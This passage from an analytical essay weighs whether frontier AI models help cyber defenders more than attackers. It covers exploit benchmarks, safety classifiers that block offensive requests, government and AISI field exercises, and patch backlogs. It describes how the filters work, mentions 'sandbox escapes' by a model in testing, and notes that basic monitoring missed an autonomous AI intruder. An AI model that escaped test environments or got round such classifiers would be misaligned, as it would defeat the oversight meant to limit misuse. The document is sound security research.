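On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 caused crashes in almost as many cases as Mythos 5 but took full control less than a third as often. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them.

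Anthropic interprets the Firefox results in the same way, but that test doesn't measure skill at finding vulnerabilities, because every model starts with the crashes. Even the partial score requires control of a processor register, which is already a step in an exploit. Opus 5 fell short at completing the exploit. Once it had partial control, it succeeded in 60% of trials (131 of 218), compared with 98% for Mythos 5 (221 of 225).

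### Where the gap narrows

On ExploitBench, Opus 5 wrote 75% as many full exploits as Mythos 5, compared with 59% on Firefox and 31% on OSS-Fuzz. It averaged 94% as many flags as Mythos 5, so it got nearly as far on a typical attempt but finished less often.

In ExploitGym, another test in the card, agents try to turn 869 known flaws into exploits that run unauthorized code. thezvi observes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were close with a two-hour limit, but Opus 5 fell behind with six hours. Mythos 5 apparently made better use of the extra time.

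The gap almost disappeared when the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks. In the institute's results, which Anthropic reproduces, Opus 5 completed an attack on one company network in eight of ten attempts, a rate comparable to Mythos 5's. On a second network, which had basic protections such as antivirus software, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks they had already entered.

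These networks contain outdated software, wrong settings and reused passwords. An intruder can use these weaknesses to carry out much of an attack without writing a difficult new exploit. A model that is worse at exploit development may therefore be just as dangerous to a badly protected company, the kind Murphy and Stone worry about most.

The scores of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were further apart on CyScenarioBench, a set of staged attacks with simulated employees and monitoring that responds to the intruder. Opus 5 solved 33.7% and Mythos 5 solved 47.0%. Anthropic used only nine of the benchmark's challenges, so the exact difference is uncertain.

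### Did the missing training cause the gap?

The best argument that training reduced Opus 5's offensive skill is that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 appear about equally capable in general. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Opus 5 scores 160.7 and Mythos 5 scores 159.5, a difference well within the margin of error. If the Firefox results depended only on general ability, Opus 5 should not have fallen so far behind.

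But strong exploitation doesn't require security training. Anthropic states that it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, for these skills either. *Firefox 147*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card, reports that it wrote full exploits in 72.4% of the Firefox trials. This is 20 percentage points more than Opus 5, so something other than deliberate training must account for at least that difference. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic also didn't optimize for security, wrote no full exploits on ExploitBench, while Opus 5 wrote 99. The range among models without special training is wider than the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

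Exploitation may also simply be harder. Suppose that finding a flaw takes two steps and exploiting it takes twenty, and that one model succeeds at each step 97% of the time and another 99%. Their chances of finding the flaw are

0.97^2 ≈ 94% and 0.99^2 ≈ 98%

while their chances of completing the exploit are

0.97^20 ≈ 54% and 0.99^20 ≈ 82%.

The second model is slightly more reliable at everything and has no special skill at exploitation, yet it leads by 4 points on one task and 27 on the other. A small difference in general reliability would explain the ExploitGym result, where the models' scores diverged only with more time, at least as well as a difference in training would.

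The near-equal scores for finding are also doubtful. Mythos 5.1 wrote more exploits than Mythos 5 on all three tests in the table but scored slightly lower on finding. The three strongest models scored within two points of each other, which could mean they had found nearly everything this test can reveal. Anthropic chose entry points with known crashing inputs, so the test leaves out the places where a crash is hardest to find. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a similar problem in early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Scores on many of those benchmarks were close to the maximum, which hid a large difference in the models' ability to develop exploits.

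The difference in full exploits on OSS-Fuzz also comes from only 17 exploits, split 13 to 4. If the two models were equally likely to produce each one, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20. The Firefox gap is much larger, but its 250 trials are not independent evidence, because a model can pass many of them by repeatedly choosing the same easily exploited bug.

A matched pair of models would give a clearer answer, and Anthropic has not published one. A developer could train two copies of the same model identically, except that one copy also practices finding and patching. Let R be the share of flaws that a copy repairs and E the share that it exploits, with safeguards off. The effect of the extra training on the balance is

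(R₁ − R₀) − (E₁ − E₀)

where 1 marks the copy with the extra training and 0 the copy without it. If repair rose by 15 points and exploitation by 5, the result would be +10. If both rose by 15, the training would have made a better defender and an equally improved attacker. Sonnet 4.5 might have provided such a comparison, but Anthropic's published results for it do not include an untrained copy.

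### Finding is not the same as defending

Even if missing training did cause the gap, the gap is between finding flaws and exploiting them, and attackers also need to find flaws. To establish that defense had separated from offense, Anthropic would have to show that Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 at repairing flaws, or at other defensive work, while being worse at attack.

The card's chapter on cybersecurity contains no patching score. The closest figures it gives are for how often safety filters block defensive requests. Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out sessions that were purely defensive, such as patching known flaws, responding to incidents and managing settings. The filters on Opus 5 blocked far fewer of these than the filters on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Block rates are useful when choosing a model, but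 they only measure whether it will answer, and the patch it supplies may still be wrong.

In the nonpublic environments that Heldt and colleagues built, Opus 5 scored much higher on attack than on repair. The two scales are not equivalent, but nothing in this result suggests that the model kept its defensive skill while losing its offensive skill.

There is less evidence on how well the Mythos models repair vulnerabilities. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Fable 5 in Claude Code on its own benchmark of repairing vulnerabilities in real code. The model's fixes passed functional checks on 59.8% of tasks but security checks on only 19.0%. The company points out that Anthropic's headline tests mostly measure reproducing and attacking flaws, so a high score on them doesn't necessarily mean a model is good at repair. But Endor Labs tested Fable 5 with its filters on, which may have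 lowered the score.

### Skills that improve together

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is evidence against a separation between defensive and offensive skill. Anthropic attributes the model's security skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and says the same improvements made the model much better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The figures it gives with this statement cover crashes and exploits. On an earlier OSS-Fuzz test with roughly 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 caused between 250 and 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity and reached the third level once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and took full control of ten programs. The number of crashes at those levels slightly more than doubled, while exploitation improved from almost nothing. Without a similar count for patching, the size of that improvement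 is harder to judge.

Claude Opus 5.5 supports the idea that the skills rise together. It equaled or outperformed both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every security test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic released it in September, two months after Opus 5, so the Opus models' weakness at exploitation did not last long. Opus 5.5 also led *CWE-bench*, so it is among the strongest known models at both skills.

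If Anthropic again left out security training for Opus 5.5, the model shows that general progress alone can close the gap. If Anthropic added some, Opus 5's lower score might have come partly from the earlier omission. The summary of the tests doesn't show which is true.

Results for the newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, don't resolve the question either. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic found better vulnerability discovery and fewer escapes from test environments. Better discovery could help attackers or defenders, so showing a change in the balance between them would also require separate scores for repair and exploitation.

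This evidence doesn't prove that the skills are inseparable. Mythos Preview's developer improved the model in general, without trying to keep attack and defense apart. A determined effort to separate them might still improve repair faster than attack. It could also make the model less useful for defense, because defenders use exploits too. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a system built around a specialized security model that discovers flaws in Linux, checks that they are real, assesses whether an attacker could exploit them, and writes patches. A model that couldn't judge exploitability would need help with that assessment.

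### Missing ability and blocked use

A model can score badly on attack because it lacks the skill, because it declines the task, or because a separate filter stops it. Only a lack of skill would show that a model's attack and defense skills can be separated.

Anthropic's filters are classifiers, programs that sort requests into permitted and prohibited kinds. One examines the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious cases to a second, a language model that helps decide whether to block them. By default, Opus 5's classifiers block exploit writing, penetration testing and searches for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic allows searches for flaws in source code, reasoning that a company usually has its own source code and an outside attacker often doesn't. Attackers do have the source code of open-source software, and thezvi remarks that the rule favors people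 who share only compiled programs.

The classifiers can't explain Opus 5's lower exploit scores in the table, because Anthropic had switched them off. A model may still hold back because of its training, or stop too early. Anthropic reran ExploitBench with a message telling the model to continue whenever it stopped before the limit. Opus 5's average rose from 9.62 flags to 10.14, so stopping too early accounted for a small part of its shortfall in the first version.

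Blocking can greatly change a model's score, as in the case of Mythos and Fable. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, the first for a few trusted partners and the second for the public with stricter safeguards. On most interfaces for the later Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 answers any flagged request. Anthropic found that its classifiers consistently flagged the security tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. On the Firefox test, that implies a success rate of about 9% for Fable 5.1 and 98% for Mythos 5.1, although the underlying model is the same.

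The same substitution can make a model look worse at finding flaws. OSS-Fuzz asks for an exploit as well as a flaw, so Opus 4.8 would answer the flagged attempts and find flaws in about 38.5% of them, half of what Mythos 5.1 achieved. But Fable 5.1's rules allow a developer to ask for flaws in source code without asking for an exploit. That developer may get the stronger model's answer, in which case the benchmark would underestimate the help available. Endor Labs' repair score for Fable 5 may also include patches written by Opus 4.8, because Anthropic had Opus 4.8 answer that model's flagged requests too.

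Blocking also distorts comparisons of attack with repair. Suppose a model can exploit 80 of 100 flaws and repair 60, so its repair rate is 20 points below its exploit rate. If a classifier blocks 90% of its successful exploits and 5% of its successful repairs, the evaluator counts 8 exploits and 57 repairs, which puts the repair rate 49 points above the exploit rate. The model then appears much better at defense than attack, although its abilities have not changed and it completes slightly fewer repairs.

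Verified access can reverse this effect. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program removes some blocks for approved defenders, such as those on testing vulnerabilities or hunting for bug bounties, and companies can apply for permission to do penetration testing. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), approved organizations can apply through an expanded version of the program to use Mythos itself. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber also gives verified users more freedom. Two evaluators can therefore get very different scores from the same test on the same model because one has a verified account, as happened to Kassianik and colleagues with GPT-5.6 Sol.

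The appropriate score depends on who will use it. Researchers studying whether defensive and offensive skills can be separated need results with the safeguards off and any remaining refusals counted separately from failed attempts. A hospital choosing a tool to patch its software needs results from an ordinary account, including blocked requests and answers from a substitute model. Neither result may be a good guide for a security company with verified access, because its permissions fall between those two cases.

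## Evidence from defenders using AI in real organizations

Defenders in a real organization don't know in advance what is wrong with their systems. They have to decide which of an AI's reports to believe, and a repair protects nobody until someone installs it. Several organizations have published figures on what defenders achieved with AI, but most had no comparison group, so their figures don't show how much defenders would have achieved without it.

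### A month of government hackathons

In 2026, teams from nine British government organizations met every week for a month to search the government's public code with frontier AI models. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that the organizations spent £13,000 on model use and produced 407 findings. Some were critical weaknesses that could have let an outsider skip a login, read private data or run programs on a server. The organizations fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

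One critical flaw was in the automation behind a major digital service. The service's code was on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, and anyone could comment on a proposed change. A specially worded comment would start an automated job, which copied text from the comment into a command and ran the command. An attacker could have used this to steal the secret keys available to the job and perhaps to tamper with the code. GitHub's usual protection against changes from strangers didn't apply, because a comment, rather than a proposed change, started the job.

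Model use cost about £32 per finding, but that is not the cost of a repaired flaw. It excludes staff time, and in one team somebody checked every line of the AI's output. The 407 findings also include weaknesses that the owners already knew about and had contained by other means. Another team ran four conventional scanners first and gave the results to the model, so the team would have had some of its findings without AI. The centre doesn't say how many findings were critical or what share of reports turned out to be wrong.

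Nobody searched the same code for a month without AI for comparison. Specialists from the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped the teams, who might have found many of the flaws with older tools given that much expert help. Running the four scanners alone on every repository would have given at least a rough baseline. The NCSC does report that the models traced flaws from one service into another, which it says traditional scanners can't do.

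According to the centre, the choice of model mattered less than how the teams divided the work, and many models below the best scanned code about equally well. If so, attackers don't need the most restricted models to search the same public code. The government had the advantage that it could repair what it found, though the centre warns that agents produce findings far faster than people can check them.

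### Attacking one's own cloud

AISI used AI to look for unsafe settings in its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. For two weeks its staff worked on a staging copy, which had the same defenses as the live platform but contained no real data. They assumed an intruder already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and wanted to reach other people's data or steal credentials.

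AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares three methods.

| Method | What the model did | Human effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Read the platform's source code | Least to start, most overall | The most reports rated high or critical, many of them minor or not exploitable |
| Automated probing | Attacked the staging copy by itself | Engineers had to build the test setup | A working route to other users' data |
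| Guided attack | Attacked while a researcher approved each action | A specialist took part throughout | The same underlying misconfiguration |

The route took five steps and needed no action from the victim. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole exercise cost less than £1,000 in model time. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

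Code review took a lot of experienced engineers' time because only they could judge the results. Some of the reported problems were deliberate compromises by the platform's designers. Others were harmless because of a protection elsewhere in the code, which the model had not checked. A successful attack resolves most of these doubts because it shows that the protections don't stop it.

Here the model's attack skill made it a better defensive tool. Repair benchmarks can require a patch without an exploit, but AISI got its most useful results by letting the model break in. This supports Zhuo and colleagues' view that defenders need agents that can hack, at least for finding settings that look safe individually but together allow an attack. However, an intruder with the same model and starting access might have found the route for a similar price. AISI still had advantages over such an intruder,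 including the source code and a copy of the platform where failed attacks did no harm.

In AISI's monitoring, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected some of the aggressive behavior, such as repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials.

### From a finding to a patch

The largest public record of what happens after defenders find vulnerabilities comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic started the project in April 2026 to let selected organizations search important software with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first month. Anthropic gives no total for how many the partners repaired.

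The record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic searches for vulnerabilities itself. Six outside security firms check some of the findings before they go to the maintainers, who can also ask for unchecked findings. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026) recorded early totals in a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

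| Count, all levels of severity | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 of them (94.2%) to be real. Only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. Maintainers also received 3,225 reports that had not been checked by an outside firm.

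Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by 3,491 and the number of patches by 532, so reported flaws with no known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers were releasing about 23 patches a week. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. These figures probably overstate the problem, because some of the unchecked reports will be false alarms, many reports are probably recent, and Anthropic may not notice a patch that a project releases without an announcement. On the other hand, a patch counted on the dashboard may not have reached the people who use the software.

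In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws already patched, and at the time maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them (14%). If maintainers patched 14 of 100 flaws after two weeks and left the other 86 open for at least three months, the average would still be two weeks. A more useful figure would be the share of flaws patched within 90 days of the report, counting only those reported at least 90 days ago.

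### Disagreements over the count

Critics have read the same record much less favorably. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. Anthropic's public ledger partly addresses the second complaint by listing a digital fingerprint of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anyone can later use the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the details, but not to confirm that the finding is a real flaw.

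VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, or 0.6%. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains most of the disagreement. Anthropic knows of patches for 629 flaws, but its ledger lists only 217 of them as "fixed". VulnCheck used the smaller number and divided it by all of Claude's findings, most of which no maintainer has received. The 0.6% therefore reflects Anthropic's whole process, and the 12% is a better guide to what maintainers do with the reports they get.

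VulnCheck also points to a jump in duplicates in the ledger, from 2 in September to about 1,670 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump suggests that some maintainers received reports of the same flaw more than once. VulnCheck takes it as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first, but it doesn't show how much Claude's discoveries overlap with those of outsiders, a figure that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would need.

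VulnCheck's doubts about accuracy are better founded. The 94.2% covers only the 17% of findings that the firms reviewed, and it counts real bugs that the maintainers won't fix. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received five supposedly confirmed Mythos findings. After hours of checking, one low-severity vulnerability remained. According to VulnCheck, 34 of Anthropic's later reports to curl are public. The project rejected 19 of them as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. KIberblick reports that, in an analysis cited by VulnCheck, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

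Both critics have a stake in the issue, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and KIberblick runs its own small search for flaws. KIberblick reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, with a reproducible demonstration for each, and says that 80% now have fixes. It sent an average of eight reports per project and Anthropic sent 7.5, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the gap between 80% and 12%. KIberblick believes that careful checking explains the gap. It may, but the flaws, the projects and the time since reporting also differed.

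GitHub and Microsoft made a similar choice in a pilot with six open-source projects, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports before contacting anyone (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

### Who has to do the repair

Patches come much faster when the organization that finds a flaw also owns the code. Anthropic says that customers of its scanning product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software in the first three weeks. That is about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week for the open-source reports. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies being able to change their own code at once, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic doesn't say how many customers took part or how serious the flaws were. It also doesn't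 report any test of the patches, and grading studies have found many AI patches defective.

Volunteers' capacity limits open-source security work. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused all its security work from September 17 to October 6 to rest its volunteers. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that the foundation still published 34 CVE records in September, more than in any earlier month. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

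Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for securing open-source software. The credits can pay for a model to check reports and draft patches, which could save volunteers a good deal of work, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept the result.

Maintainers accept many AI patches. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, a review from November 2026, describes an agent that adapted fixes for older versions of the Linux kernel. Maintainers accepted every patch it submitted, and they accepted 69% of another program's patches. The review rates the evidence for AI patches with human review as moderate. Acceptance is a demanding test because maintainers are responsible for the code afterward, but it covers only the patches that somebody thought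 good enough to submit.

The same review mentions a way to harden software without first finding its flaws. One vendor used a language model to help remove a fifth of the code that a stranger could reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. This also removed any flaws in that code, including those nobody had found, so a count of patched vulnerabilities would miss much of the benefit.

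### Analysts with and without an agent

Only one of these field studies randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product that judges whether emails reported by employees are phishing, meaning attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. The 167 participants were security analysts from outside the company, and each had to judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported.

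Bono divided them into three groups. The control group of 52 saw the emails in random order. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and reasons, with the emails it judged malicious at the top. The remaining 59 saw the emails in that same order but didn't know an AI had sorted them, which let Bono separate the effect of the order from the effect of the explanations.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection. To see how analysts would react to mistakes, Bono reversed its verdict on some emails and supplied a plausible reason for each false verdict. Each analyst got one malicious email labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious.

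The main result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Bono calculated this as if analysts read only the emails that the agent had flagged, which is how the product normally works. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. Only 11 of the 93 emails were malicious, so removing the 82 harmless ones would make an analyst about 8.5 times (93/11) as productive if everything else stayed the same. The measured gain was smaller, partly because analysts with the agent spent 53% longer on each malicious email.

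If the agent catches only 80% of malicious emails, and 80% of the emails it flags are malicious, the gain falls to about fivefold. Bono says this is close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. It also changes how many attacks get through. If 118 of 1,000 emails are malicious, the same proportion as in the collection, the agent catches 94 and misses 24. The table applies the error rates that Bono measured for the analysts.

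| How the analysts work | Missed among the agent's 94 catches | Missed among the agent's 24 misses | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| With its verdicts, reading every email | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| With its verdicts, reading only what it flags | 11 | 24 | 35 |

When the agent wrongly called an email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. Reading the emails the agent dismissed therefore still caught about half of the attacks it missed, all of which would otherwise have gone unnoticed. This weakens Bono's argument, based on the same result, that people may as well not read those emails. At the measured error rates, a team that read only flagged emails would miss more attacks than a team without the agent unless the agent caught at least about 93% of malicious emails.

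The difference between 21 and 35 is uncertain because each analyst saw only five malicious emails, and the drop in the share caught was not statistically significant. The trial clearly shows that the agent saves time. Whether it also stops more attacks depends on how often the agent is wrong and what the team does with the time it saves.

The participants also lacked the inside knowledge that a company's own staff have. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a roughly fourteen-month study in a university's security operations center, describes triage as requiring knowledge of the organization's own systems, users and recurring alerts. Microsoft's staff might recognize a genuine internal message that an outsider finds suspicious. The control group wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless emails, so it may have been an unusually weak comparison for the agent.

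Bono's trial measured defense without separately measuring attack skill. It needed real phishing emails as attack material, but neither the agent nor the analysts had to be able to write one. Random assignment would work just as well for judging other kinds of alert.

### Signs of more attacks

The NCSC has reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Attackers combine hacking software originally designed for authorized security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The resulting agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

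The NCSC found that these attackers use familiar weaknesses, and it says ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attack trend is therefore hard to compare with Glasswing's results. Claude mostly looks for unknown flaws in software, while the attackers are getting in through forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, so defenders could repair thousands of unknown flaws without stopping these attacks.

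It may also explain two statements that otherwise seem to conflict. On November 3, three weeks before the NCSC's post, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. If attackers rely on old mistakes, attacks can increase without more use of newly discovered vulnerabilities.

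Reports that AI attacks are increasing depend on someone recognizing that AI was used. The NCSC calls the current tools noisy and easy to detect, so investigators may notice them more often than quieter attacks, with or without AI. The review of language models in vulnerability research found confirmed cases of attackers using agents, but no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to them. Even noisy attacks can go undetected if defenders don't monitor for them, and AISI's basic alerting system missed an AI intruder completely.

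The number of published vulnerabilities is also hard to interpret. According to the same review, the number of CVE records more than doubled in 2026. The increase occurred across all types of flaw and most of the organizations that issue many records. AI probably contributed, but few records name the tool that found the flaw. A new record may mean that a defender has fixed a flaw, or that attackers have learned of one that most users haven't patched yet.

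VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, and sees this as evidence that the flaws were not very dangerous. But a flaw also counts as unexploited if maintainers repair it before any attacker finds it, which is the purpose of Glasswing. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan, cites earlier research in which exploits for unknown flaws stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their discovery. If that still holds, an early repair may prevent attacks for years, but statistics on exploitation will not include the attacks it prevented.

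The most direct evidence would compare the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation with the time until most users have installed the patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that the time to exploitation is shrinking, because agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit before the official announcement. That is plausible, since a small change in a project's public code can reveal what its developers are about to fix. Showing how much the time has changed would require dates for a large set of flaws, including flaws that nobody exploited. Without those, the average would leave out every case that was still open, as Anthropic's two-week figure does.

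### Unequal access and adoption

Attackers can also adopt AI faster than defenders. David Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Chismon cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker can try a new agent right away, but a defender who wants an agent to change settings on a working system may need permission from the people who run it, and someone has to take the blame if the agent fails.

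Tuncdogan is more optimistic about the long run. In the 2000s, people worried about automated hacking tools such as Metasploit, but serious defenders adopted the same tools, and the two sides reached a new balance with both more capable than before. On this view, the dangerous period is before defenders catch up. But Tuncdogan shares the worry in *Sovereign by necessity?* that defenders could lose access to the models they depend on.

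A rise in attacks this autumn is weak evidence about AI's effect once both attackers and defenders have adopted it. The rise could reflect a lasting advantage for attackers, or only that attackers adopted the tools first.

### What a field measurement would need

To find out whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, researchers would need to track both sides from before they adopt it and express the results in one unit, since patches and break-ins can't be subtracted from each other. That unit could be money, with losses from attacks added to the cost of defense, though for a hospital, hours without a working system might be better. Occasionally the loss that a defender prevents can also be measured in money. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

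Suppose a government gives defensive AI to half of a group of similar organizations, chosen at random, and records the yearly cost of attacks and defense for all of them. Let A be the average cost for those with the AI and B the average for those without it, with 0 for the year before and 1 for the year after. The effect of the defensive AI is

(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

If the cost rises from £100,000 to £120,000 with the AI and from £100,000 to £180,000 without it, the result is 20,000 − 80,000 = −£60,000. Defensive AI has saved each organization £60,000, but both groups are still worse off than before because it has not fully offset whatever raised the cost of attacks. To attribute that rise to attackers' use of AI, researchers would also need evidence of how the attackers got in and how costs were changing in earlier years.

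Even a randomized rollout could give misleading results. Attackers may switch from the protected organizations to the others, which raises B₁ and makes the AI look more useful than it is. The protected organizations may also find flaws in shared open-source software. If the maintainers then release patches, the other organizations benefit too, and the AI looks less useful than it is. Researchers could check for the first problem by counting attempted attacks as well as successful ones, and reduce the second by recording where each patch came from.

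A smaller version would be practical now. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre plans a second phase with more departments and non-public code. If it randomly chose which departments started first, those still waiting would provide the baseline that the hackathons lacked. Researchers could also compare the same people with and without AI, as *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) does for patching. There, developers alternate between repairing flaws by hand and with a language model, and earn credit only if the flaw is gone and the program still works. Both designs would show how much AI helps defenders who already have skills and tools, though neither would measure what attackers gain.
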